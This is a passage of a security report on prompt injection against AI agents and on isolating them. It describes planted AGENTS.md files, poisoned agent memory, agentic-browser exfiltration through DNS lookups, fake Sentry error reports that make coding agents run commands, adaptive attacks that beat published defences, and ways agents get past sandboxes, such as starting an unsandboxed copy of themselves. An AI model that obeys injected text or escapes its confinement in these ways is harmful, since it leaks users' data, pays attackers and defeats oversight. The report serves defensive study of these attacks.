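| | Hopwood's attack on Java | The attack Forever tested on Codex |
|---|---|---|
| How the file reaches the disk | The browser caches it as an image or a sound | The browser saves it as a download |
| How the program finds it | A class name with a slash at the front gives its location | Codex looks for the standard name AGENTS.md in the folder where it starts |
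| Why the program trusts it | It is on the local disk | It is in a folder where the user has worked |
| What the user has to do | Open the attacker's page | Open the page, then start Codex in Downloads and give it a task |
| What the attacker gains | Full access to the machine | A command that runs in this and later Codex sessions |
| Repair | Netscape banned the slash, then Sun stopped trusting the disk | No repair announced by early November 2026 |

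Forever describes Downloads as the one folder that the web can write to on its own, and says this had "never mattered" before. Hopwood's attack, which depended on a website's ability to write to the browser's cache, is a counterexample, as are local web pages in Firefox. The planted file can now be ordinary text, which is new in 2026.

Hopwood's attack also needed a programming error involving a slash at the front of the class name, which Netscape could fix without affecting legitimate applets. The attack on Codex needs no such error, because Codex looks for a file with a published name and any website can offer a download with that name.

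Sun's broader fix is also harder for the makers of coding agents to copy. Sun could stop trusting code just for being on the local disk because Java already had a restricted way to run untrusted code, and most local code didn't need special treatment. Developers use instruction files to direct coding agents, so an agent that ignored every such file would lose a useful feature. The makers have to separate the files the user meant as instructions from the rest, and a file's location is poor evidence of what the user meant.

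### Cloned repositories and "trust this folder"

Most AGENTS.md files reach a computer in a repository, the folder that holds a software project and its history. When a developer clones a repository, Git copies the whole project from a server. Premise 2 is literally true in this case, because the developer chose to put the folder there. But that doesn't mean the developer chose every instruction in it, and a large project may have hundreds of contributors.

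Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* describes a demonstration in which the code editor VS Code automatically loaded a repository's AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI agents, and its agent then emailed internal data to an outsider. Hostile text can also work in files that aren't meant to instruct agents. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) covers tests on README files, which explain to people how to install a project. Hidden instructions in these files led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases.

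The argument about malware from the start of this report does apply to one related case. NVIDIA researchers showed that a compromised dependency (outside code that a project relies on) could write an AGENTS.md file that Codex then followed. As they acknowledge, the attacker can already run code on the machine. The planted file doesn't give the attacker initial access, but it may help them hide or alter what the agent writes.

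Some files in a repository work more like programs. A settings file can name a command for the editor to run. Google Cloud describes a real case in which a settings file in a supposed coding challenge made the editor download and run code from the internet. Security tools failed to detect it for several days. Git has similar settings, but cloning doesn't copy them from the server, presumably to avoid this danger. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports a warning from the security firm Manifold that these settings are included when someone sends the whole folder as a zip file or on a USB stick. An agent that uses Git to check the project's state in the background may then run the attacker's program.

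Many coding tools ask the user whether to trust a folder before loading such files, rather than trusting them because they are on the disk. But saying yes permits a great deal. Adversa, a security company, tried the same malicious repository on the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Copilot. As soon as the user accepted the prompt, all four let the repository approve and start its own MCP server, according to Adversa's Serge Malenkovich, quoted by Fixed Intel. All four also made "yes" the default, so the user only had to press Enter.

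The user has to decide whether to trust a folder before the agent can help inspect it, so the decision covers files the user hasn't read and can cover files that don't exist yet. Someone who trusted Downloads in March so the agent could rename some photographs has in effect trusted an AGENTS.md that a website saves there in October. A project folder also changes each time the developer fetches other people's latest work.

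Tying approval to a file's contents would solve part of this problem. The developer tool direnv, which loads settings when someone enters a folder, ignores a settings file until the user approves it and requires approval again if the file changes. An agent could do the same for instruction files and for settings that start programs. An earlier approval would then no longer cover a new file, though people who press Enter out of habit would still approve bad ones.

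### Memory that the agent wrote itself

Many agents save notes between sessions, often in ordinary files, so that the user doesn't have to repeat things. Anything that runs with the user's permissions can often access these files, which is the starting point for SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a toolkit for examining what agents such as Codex and Claude Code leave on a machine. The earlier attack on the coding agent Serena used DNS rebinding to write to this kind of memory from a web page.

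An attacker may not need access to a local file, because the agent can be led to write the attacker's content into it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes how this could happen in OpenClaw. A stranger emails the user a tip about a "daily health-check" that includes a web address. The agent summarises the email in its memory and keeps the address. Days later, the user asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent finds its note and creates a scheduled task that sends reports to that address. OpenClaw lets only the owner create scheduled tasks, but it accepts this one because the user who asked for it is the owner.

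Maloyan and Namiot confirmed in OpenClaw's source code that it would accept an outside address in such a task. They haven't yet measured how often a complete attack would succeed, so the example shows only that the attack path exists. They also describe an agent copying a line from a web guide into a file that the user's command line runs at startup, where the line would then run without the agent. A download label wouldn't help here because the agent wrote the file itself, so no browser marked it.

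Saved memory is the hardest of these cases for premise 2, because the user's own agent created the file, in the right folder, while doing a job the user had requested. Suppose the agent with the invoice saves the supplier's supposed new bank details for next time instead of paying immediately. The user then deletes the PDF. When the user asks the agent to pay the same supplier a month later, the agent takes the stranger's account number from its own notes.

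## What changes when the local program follows text it reads

In most of the attacks on browsers and on Java, a stranger's code ran inside a program that the user had started, and the defences checked where that code came from. A stranger can steer an agent without any code, by writing a sentence that the agent reads while doing a job for the user. The model's next action then depends partly on that sentence. The agent is a genuine program, signed by its maker and started by the user, but premise 3 of the local-trust inference fails because the agent isn't acting only on the user's wishes.

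The customer who overwrote Tymshare's billing records didn't need code either, only a file name. But the file name could only change where the compiler wrote its output, whereas text that an agent reads can lead it to do anything its tools allow.

### One context, several authors

Most software has a way to keep instructions separate from data. For instance, when a website looks up a customer in a database, a careful developer has it send the command first, with a placeholder for the customer's name. The database then treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name, even if someone typed a command there.

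Nobody has built a reliable equivalent for language models. The context is a single sequence of text, and the model computes each next piece of output from all of it. The agent's program marks which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give text from tools less authority. This makes a model less likely to obey a stranger's instructions, but the stranger's words can still influence the output because the model has to read them to do its job. Security engineers call this the instruction-data problem, and prompt injection exploits it.

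In a direct injection, the attacker types text to the model, while in an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or an email. An indirect injection may work without any action by the user, as with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker take data (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

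In the invoice example, the agent's loop runs like this:

1. At the start, every word in the context comes from the user or from the maker of software the user chose.
2. The model's output calls for the file-reading tool. The tool extracts the text of the PDF and adds it to the context. Plain text has no colour, so the white lines arrive looking like all the others.
3. The model chooses again. The context now contains the user's request to pay and the stranger's bank details, along with the demand for the password file. The model produces a call to pay 1,200 euros into the stranger's account.
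4. The program runs the call, and the accounting service receives a correctly formed request from 127.0.0.1.

Premise 3 fails at step 3, before the agent has contacted any service. The call the model produces contains an account number and an amount, but no record of whose words led to it.

The agent can't ignore the PDF, because the user wants the payment to depend on what the supplier wrote. A well-trained model might refuse the demand for the password file, but the new bank details can be a false statement rather than an instruction. A model that ignored every hidden instruction could therefore still pay the thief, as a careful human clerk might.

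### What the older repairs compare

Each of the earlier repairs separates one kind of request or file from another. None of them separates the user's influence on the agent from the stranger's:

| Repair | What it tells apart | What it finds in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Host header check | Requests that use the service's own name, and requests that use another | The right name |
| Origin check | Requests from the service's own pages, and requests from other sites | No Origin header, or the service's own if the agent uses the payment page |
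| Secret token or login | Clients that have the secret, and clients that don't | A valid secret, because the user signed the agent in |
| Browser permission for local requests | Public web pages, and everything else | No public page making a request |
| Download mark | Files from the internet, and files made on the computer | Perhaps a mark, on a file the user asked the agent to read |

All of these except the download mark examine a request, and by then the model has already combined the two authors' words. The download mark does show that somebody else may have written the PDF, but it is attached to the file, and an ordinary file-reading tool passes only the text to the model.

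### Trail of Bits' attacks on agentic browsers

An agentic browser has a built-in agent that can open pages, read them and act on them, often with the user's logins. In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which describes attacks on several such browsers. The company didn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. It also gave no success rates, so the paper shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they worked.

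In one of them, the attacker learned a user's name from a site where the user was signed in:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise a page that the attacker wrote. The page includes text that redefines "summarise" to mean carrying out a list of instructions.
2. Following the list, the agent opens a page on the other site. The browser attaches the user's cookies, and the agent reads the name.
3. The agent puts the name at the front of a Wikipedia address, as in John.wikipedia.org, and opens it.
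4. No such site exists, but the browser still has to look the address up. Anyone who can watch the unencrypted DNS traffic learns the name.

The odd use of Wikipedia gets around rules that let agents open only approved domains. In another version, Trail of Bits sent the data out through unusual Google searches, which a website's owner can monitor with Google's tools.

Trail of Bits calls this leak functionally identical to cross-site request forgery. It is worse in one respect, because the agent can read the reply and send its contents to another site, which the script behind an ordinary forged request cannot do. Trail of Bits therefore wants browser makers to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

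The attacker's text can also be on the same site as the private data. The researchers sent a user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked the agent to summarize the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and leaked them. Comparing origins wouldn't have distinguished the attacker's message from the user's other messages, because Instagram had served them all.

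Another attack reproduces the login forgery that Barth and colleagues described in 2008. The agent opened a sign-in link on the attacker's page, and the link silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. Trail of Bits also got agents to report that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. The source document included an instruction to say it was about butterflies if the user asked for a summary, so asking for one would not have revealed the false claim.

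All four of the injected texts that Trail of Bits printed include some version of the local-trust inference. One says, "We are working with local webpages, files, and servers, so everything is trusted." This was false, since the text was on a public website. Trail of Bits doesn't report trying the attacks without such a sentence, so it's unclear how much the sentence contributed. Engineers used to build the inference into address checks, so an attacker had to get a connection onto the loopback to exploit it. Now an attacker can assert it in the text itself, and the model may have no other evidence of where the text came from.

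### Agentjacking

In June 2026 Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published an attack on coding agents called "agentjacking". The attack goes through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that software sends these reports using a key that is public by design, because websites include it in the code they send to every visitor. The key lets its holder send reports but not read them. Publishing it was reasonable while only people read the reports, since a false report would mostly waste a developer's time.

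Tenet sent a false error report containing a command, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice for fixing the error. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server, finds the apparent advice and runs the command with the developer's full privileges. Foreign code does run on the machine, but only after a stranger's text has led the agent to run it.

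Each step in this chain is permitted. Sentry accepts a report with a valid key, and the developer connected the agent to Sentry and asked it to fix errors. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, security tools have trouble detecting the attack because it looks like authorised activity by the user. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that firewalls and the monitoring software on developers' machines missed it.

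Muncaster reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents in advance to ignore untrusted data did not stop them from running the code. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 organisations as exposed because an attacker could use their keys to send false reports, though probably fewer of them let an agent read those reports. Tenet also writes that more than 100 agents acted on false errors "in controlled testing", while SC Media writes that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran the test code. Both may be describing the same tests, but their accounts suggest different things about how far the attack got outside a laboratory.

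Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June, and Sentry added a filter for this kind of content. A filter can catch wording somebody has seen before. Sentry can't easily exclude all text from outsiders, because an error report often has to quote whatever the software was processing when it failed.

### Running the model on the user's own device

Sentry and the agentic browsers both bring in text from the internet. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from June 2026, describes tests of two products that bear on whether keeping everything on one machine would help. Tabstack, from Mozilla, is a cloud service that browses the web for other programs. Cotypist is a Mac program that suggests the next words as the user types, using a model that runs entirely on the computer.

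Brave's researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page in which they had hidden instructions. Instead of writing a summary, the agent went to a form on another site, filled it in with the conversation so far and submitted it. In its written reasoning, it treated the hidden instructions as directions for completing the summary and noted no conflict with the user's request. Mozilla confirmed a fix within three weeks of the report.

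Cotypist, the on-device program, had the same weakness. Text that the researchers placed in a local document made it suggest the word "BANANA" while the user was typing about the weather in London. They also got it to suggest the user's credentials.

Cotypist could do far less harm than Tabstack, but only because it can't take actions and the user has to press Tab to accept each suggestion. If the same model had a tool for sending mail, that protection would be gone. The two products differ in too many ways for these tests to show whether local or cloud models are more vulnerable to prompt injection. Brave expects local models to be at higher risk because they are usually less capable. That is plausible, but the tests didn't measure it.

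Attacks on a local model may also be easier to prepare. If anyone can download the model, an attacker can test thousands of versions of an invoice on their own computer until one works, without any company noticing. The vendor of a hosted model can at least watch for suspicious attempts.

### Will better models learn to ignore such text?

Developers have made real progress against prompt injection, which may be only a weakness of immature models that further training will remove. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and was more excited about this than about the model's other scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations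 of one model released in September, calls that model the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

On 7 October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross. About one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. The tests may differ in difficulty, but a gap in this direction makes sense. A model can learn to distrust a user who tries to override the developer, but it has to use a document's contents even when it shouldn't obey them. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that handles invoices.

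Results also vary with what the agent is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

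### When the attacker knows the defence

A fixed set of test attacks measures how well a model resists attacks that its developers could have seen, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the text until the attack works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers on these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Some of the researchers who ran the new tests work at companies that train the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

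Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes a text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next version. One method uses a language model to vary the most promising texts, and another trains a model to write better attacks. These are the results for several of the defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it should work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
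|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers show the model which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The program repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector looks for hostile text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for hostile text | 71% |
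| MELON | The program runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively beat every defence.

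Many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks. One was a short note saying that, under a new company policy, staff had to log each calendar change by deleting a particular file. A detector that blocked such notes would also block a lot of ordinary office mail. A fraudulent invoice that announces new bank details is hard to block for the same reason.

These experiments favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computing power, and their program received a confidence score after each try against the detectors. An attacker who mails an invoice to a stranger's agent usually gets no score back, but can buy a copy of the agent to practise on if it is a commercial product. The results concern defences from 2025 and earlier, so they don't give a success rate for the newest models. They are better evidence about testing, because a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks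 was almost no guide to how a defence would do against someone trying to beat it.

Developers have since begun to train against adaptive attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to write attacks by competing against other models, and says OpenAI's latest models had already "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of attack scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In one test, GPT-Red got an agent running a vending machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI uses the attacks to train its models, and reported that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of difficult direct injections.

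This is the most promising version of the objection, because the model practises against an opponent that also improves. However, people still outdid the automated attacks in the 2025 contest, and less than a year later OpenAI reported a large advantage for its automated attacker. Although the tests were different, they suggest that skilled attacks are becoming easier to automate, which is discouraging. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products, but someone else could train a similar model.

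Independent testers have still been able to steer strong models. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (July 2026), veganmosfet asked Fable 5 to summarise a software project that contained only a short README file. The file drew the agent into a series of small puzzles, and running a stranger's program came to seem like the next step in solving them. In two of ten runs the agent inspected the program carefully and refused to run it, and four runs set off safety classifiers. veganmosfet thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than Claude Opus 4.8, but it could still end up running the program without asking. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol* (2026), an update published the following week, describes similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents in the update's tests ran in a mode that skips requests for approval. Ten runs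 by one tester can't establish a rate, but they do show that a determined individual could still succeed against a leading model that summer.

### An invoice attack that counted as a failure

*GreyZone*, a benchmark by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026), comes closest to the invoice example. It tested four automated services that companies use to look for weaknesses in their agents. Each service attacked ten open-source applications in 46 scenarios, running each scenario three times, for a total of 552 runs. A service could send up to ten messages in a direct attack and adapt to the replies, but it got only one injection in an indirect attack.

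The services succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of runs. These figures are weak evidence about the best models, because the applications used GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were small and fairly old by then. Results also varied sharply by scenario. Every run succeeded in seven scenarios, including one in which an email agent sent phishing messages, and no run succeeded in 28 others.

One of those 28 involved an invoice from a supplier called Contoso. The attacker could write the note on the invoice, and the user then asked a banking assistant to help pay it. The benchmark counted an attack as successful only if money went to the attacker, Alice, which happened in none of 12 runs. But in a run that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the assistant read the note, chose Alice as the payee, and asked the user to confirm the payment. The test ended there because nobody was present to answer.

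So the benchmark recorded a failed attack even though the model had followed the stranger's instructions. The money stayed in the account because the assistant asked for confirmation, as its developer's instructions required. Those instructions are text in the same context as the note, and this note contained nothing meant to override them. Zhou and colleagues caution that a run without a violation means only that the service didn't demonstrate the attack, not that the agent is secure.

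### What a low rate guarantees

A low attack success rate is useful because it stops careless attackers and makes the others spend time preparing. Someone choosing an agent to handle invoices should prefer one that resists 97% of indirect attacks to one that resists 75%.

It is harder to say what the rate means for a particular user, because repeated attempts are not independent. If they were, an attacker with a 2.87% chance per attempt against GPT-6 Sol would have an even chance of succeeding by the 24th email. Opus 4.6's measured rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200, but eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. Some targets apparently resist nearly every attack, while others fail quickly. This variation helps users whose agents are doing the resistant kind of task. It also helps an attacker who finds a text that works, because the same text will probably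 work again on the same product, and sending it to 10,000 companies takes little more effort than sending it to one.

Access checks offer a different kind of assurance because they are meant to enforce rules that make no exceptions for persuasive requests. When Windows refuses to let one user open another's file, rewording the request doesn't change the result. Such checks can have bugs, but engineers can find and fix them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares building a model that is always helpful and harmless to building software that is always helpful and harmless. Engineers have learned from decades of security practice not to rely on achieving that in software, so they decide what an attacker might do and design the system around it.

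Injection benchmarks also leave out some ways of misleading an agent. Mythos 5.1 did very well on the injection benchmark, but Anthropic's September system card says that it accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. An invoice that says the finance department has approved the new account makes that kind of claim. Other attacks involve no hostile text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that any other browser extension could forge the click that starts one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, including tasks that read the user's Gmail. A model that ignored every injected instruction would still have carried out the task, because Claude for Chrome passed the click on as the user's own.

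Finally, the success rate applies to one model in one program, and the accounting service cannot identify which model is connecting. It receives a connection from 127.0.0.1 and a valid login, which could come from GPT-6 Sol, from a small model on the laptop that follows any instructions it reads, or from the user's own browser. If the service accepts the request because it is local, it treats all three as the user.

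## Giving the agent an identity and an environment of its own

If the agent had its own identity, the accounting service could tell it apart from the user's browser. In the same way, a company gives a new clerk a separate login and the key to one filing cabinet instead of the director's password. Chen and colleagues similarly liken an agent to a partially trusted human delegate whose authority needs limits. In October 2026, Microsoft wrote that an agent "cannot be its own security authority", so something outside the agent has to enforce those limits.

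This approach drops premise 3 of the local-trust inference, that whatever the user started acts only on the user's wishes. It treats the agent as a separate principal and gives it fewer permissions than the user has, because the agent may do things the user doesn't want.

### Five kinds of separation

The weakest measure is to make every local service require a credential, as Microsoft advised after the AutoJack attack. If the agent has its own credential, the accounting service can identify the agent, record its payments separately and revoke its access without locking the user out. But while the agent runs in the user's account, other programs in that account can usually read the credential and use it to impersonate the agent. The agent may also find the user's own credentials and impersonate the user.

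If the agent runs under a separate operating system account, its processes have a different identity, and the system refuses them any file that only the user may open. However, every account can normally use the loopback interface, so an accounting service that trusts 127.0.0.1 would still accept the agent's connections. Local services therefore need authentication as well.

A sandbox restricts a process more finely than account permissions do. The operating system blocks certain file and network operations by that process and any program it starts, even if the account would allow them.

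A container gives a group of programs their own view of the file system and usually of the network, but the programs still use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. Inside either one, 127.0.0.1 normally means the container or virtual machine itself, so the agent can't reach an accounting service on the user's computer until somebody opens a route.

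| Measure | What it keeps apart | What the agent still shares with the user |
|---|---|---|
| A credential for each local service | Clients that hold different secrets | The user's account, with its files and programs |
| A separate account | Private files and running programs | The kernel, the loopback, and anything open to all accounts |
| A sandbox | Permitted files and network destinations, and all others | The kernel, and whatever the rules permit |
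| A container | Most files and processes, and usually the loopback | The kernel, and any folders the user connects |
| A virtual machine | The whole operating system | The hardware, and any folders or logins the user passes in |

This order of strength is only rough, because protection also depends heavily on what the user puts inside the boundary. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has. A virtual machine that contains all the user's passwords protects them less well than a simple sandbox without them.

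### Agent accounts on Windows

In late 2025 Microsoft began offering separate accounts for agents in preview versions of Windows. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that the feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Each agent gets its own account and works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so it can click through applications while the user does something else. Microsoft considers this more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks.

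Copilot Actions, an assistant that operates applications and files, is one product that uses the feature. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the applications it operates run under the agent's account, and Microsoft will apply its usual policy for fixing security flaws to the workspace's boundaries. This is safer than running the agent in the user's own account.

The file permissions are much coarser than the accounts. An agent account starts with little access to the user's profile, the folder that holds most personal files. Windows can then give it read and write access to six folders inside the profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Since a preview build in December 2025, Windows asks the user first. For each agent, the user can always allow access, decide every time, or never allow it.

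As Microsoft describes these options, each covers all six folders together, so a user who lets an agent open an invoice in Downloads also lets it read and change everything in Documents. Microsoft says on the same page that agents' privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and permanent access to six folders hardly meets that standard. The agent can also use any application installed for all users of the computer, and any folder that all signed-in accounts can read.

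In June 2026 Microsoft announced a more flexible system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer writes a policy that lists what an agent may use, and Windows enforces it with a choice of barriers. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes four of them for Windows programs:

- Process isolation limits the files and internet domains that a program can reach while leaving it in the user's environment. GitHub's command-line coding agent uses this for code that its model generates.
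- Session isolation runs the agent under a distinct account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard input. The agent can't imitate one of the user's windows or type into the user's programs. Windows also records its activity under its own identity.
- A micro-VM is a small virtual machine for riskier work, such as running untrusted code. In June this was still a plan.
- Windows 365 for Agents runs the whole agent on a disposable computer in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft planned to bring it under the same policies later.

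MXC became generally available in October. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that tools for company administrators to manage MXC's process containers would follow "soon".

### Claude Code's sandbox

Coding agents are harder to separate from the user because they work on the user's own projects with the user's own tools. Claude Code can run the model's shell commands in a sandbox, which is off by default. With the sandbox on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Claude Code normally asks before a command contacts a new internet domain.

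The sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, on a Mac. On Windows, it works only inside Microsoft's Linux environment. macOS separately asks for consent when an application first opens the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder. But when an agent runs in a terminal window, that consent generally applies to the terminal program, so it also covers everything else the user runs there.

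The main benefit for the user is fewer interruptions. Because the operating system enforces the limits, Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking for approval.

Claude's own tools for reading and editing files run outside Claude Code's sandbox, and so do local MCP servers, which have the user's full access. If the user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a password file, Claude's file-reading tool can still open it unless a separate permission rule blocks that too. To put everything inside one boundary, the user has to run the whole Claude Code program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox.

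Reading is also less restricted than writing. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2025, sandboxed commands could by default read the entire computer, except for certain denied directories. This makes limits on network access important. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without them, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private login keys, and that without limits on file access, it could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access.

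### How Codex runs commands on Windows

In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including harmless file reads, or let Codex do anything. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI built a sandbox and why it ended up creating separate accounts.

OpenAI wanted Codex to be able to read files almost anywhere, but write only in the project folder and use the internet only with permission. Restricting writes was fairly easy. Windows attaches permissions to security identifiers, and software can create an identifier that belongs to no real person. OpenAI created one called sandbox-write and gave it write access to the project folder. Codex then ran each command with a special token. Under this token, Windows allows a write only if both the user's account and at least one identifier on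 a short list that includes sandbox-write have permission.

Restricting the network was harder. The first prototype set options that made common tools send their internet traffic to a dead address, but any program could ignore those options and connect directly. The prototype also exempted loopback traffic, presumably so that developers could still reach their own test servers, but an accounting service on the same machine would have been reachable too.

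OpenAI wanted to use Windows Firewall, which can block traffic from a particular account or program. It can't match the extra identifier in a restricted token. A rule against the user's account would have cut off the user too, and a rule against Python would have blocked every Python program on the machine. The sandboxed commands therefore had to run as somebody else:

1. During setup, which needs an administrator's approval, Codex creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outbound network access for the offline account.
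2. When the model calls for a command, Codex starts a small helper program under one of these accounts.
3. The helper creates a restricted token, as in the prototype, and starts the command with it.
4. Any program that the command starts has the same restrictions.

Separate accounts created a new problem because Codex was supposed to read whatever the user could, but one Windows user normally can't read another's profile. So the setup program gives the sandbox accounts read access to the user's profile. This makes sense for a programming tool, which constantly reads settings and code scattered around the disk, but it removes the protection that would otherwise have kept the agent away from the user's private files. Even when the agent has a separate account, someone still has to decide what that account may read.

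### Ways around the boundary

Sandboxes have flaws that a program inside can exploit to escape. Containers are especially exposed to kernel flaws because they share the host's kernel. Microsoft is planning micro-VMs, which put a hardware-backed barrier between the agent and the rest of the machine, and says one reason is that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

Many escapes don't require a flaw in the sandbox, because Claude Code has a built-in way to run commands outside it. Some tools don't work under the sandbox's restrictions, so when a command fails, Claude may ask to rerun it unsandboxed. In the standard mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve this, but if the user has already allowed the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Users can disable these retries. By default, Claude Code also carries on without a sandbox if none is available, but users can make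 it refuse to start instead.

An agent can also get around its sandbox by writing a file that a program outside the sandbox later reads. Suppose the user exempts a build tool from the sandbox, and the tool takes its instructions from a file in the project folder. The agent is allowed to write to that folder, so it can change the file and then run the tool with the user's full access. On Windows, Codex's sandbox blocks writes to a few sensitive folders inside the project, including the one where Git keeps its settings and history.

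In the AGENTS.md attack, Codex got past its own sandbox by starting an unsandboxed copy of itself. The developer or administrator has to keep the sandbox's settings out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can change them can remove its own restrictions. MXC's policies are outside the agent's control for this reason. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a similar rule in the company's own configuration, which allows Codex's two sandboxed modes but not the unrestricted one.

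### What isolation does to the invoice attack

Suppose the agent runs under its own account, which can read the invoice but not the password file. The hidden text may lead the model to try to open that file, but the operating system will block the attempt unless the system has a flaw that the agent can exploit.

This works only if the permissions exclude the file. If the passwords are in Documents, the Windows grant that gave the agent access to Downloads also gave it access to them. In the Codex sandbox on Windows, a command can probably read them anywhere in the user's profile. The firewall would stop that command from mailing the passwords out, but the command's output goes back into the model's context. If the agent also has a mail tool outside the sandbox, it can put the passwords in a message. To protect the file, the user has to make sure that none of the agent's tools can read it,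 or that none of them can send data out.

A separate identity and environment would not stop the agent from acting on the false bank details, because paying the thief takes the same permissions as paying the supplier. To do its job, the agent must be able to read the invoice, reach the accounting service and make a payment. Even on a virtual machine or a cloud computer, it would need a connection to the accounting service, and the fraudulent payment would use that same connection.

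Giving an agent its own account and environment limits what it can access, but doesn't control whose instructions it follows when it uses that access. A browser separates websites by origin, but an agent's account doesn't separate the people whose text is in its context. The agent acts with the same permissions whichever of them it follows.

A separate identity still helps after the theft. The accounting service would log the payment as the agent's, whereas in the original design the payment would have looked like the user's. The user could revoke the agent's credential at once. But the log would not record that a stranger had supplied the account number. The accounting service could also let the agent record invoices but not pay them, which would stop the theft by leaving payment to the user.

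### Does a confined agent stay useful?

A strong objection to isolation is that people install an agent so that it can use their files and accounts, and one that can reach neither is a chatbot. OpenAI's experience supports this objection. Wiesen rejected AppContainer, Windows' native application sandbox, because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, while Codex may run any tool a developer uses. He also rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex has to work on the user's actual project. Windows Sandbox also isn't available on Windows Home.

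The usual reply is to give the agent only the access its current task requires. Microsoft's example is a coding agent that has to update a website. It may read and change the site's code, and it may read the production server's settings to understand how the site runs, but it may not change them. The agent might decide that editing those settings is the quickest solution, which would be reasonable from its point of view but could take the site down. This policy blocks the edit and lets the agent continue with the rest of the work.

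Similar grants already exist. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* shows the coding service Replit building a file-cleanup program from one folder the user selected. Codex users can make particular folders writable, which OpenAI recommends over removing the sandbox. For its own staff, OpenAI allows Codex to contact expected internet addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, so routine work continues without open internet access.

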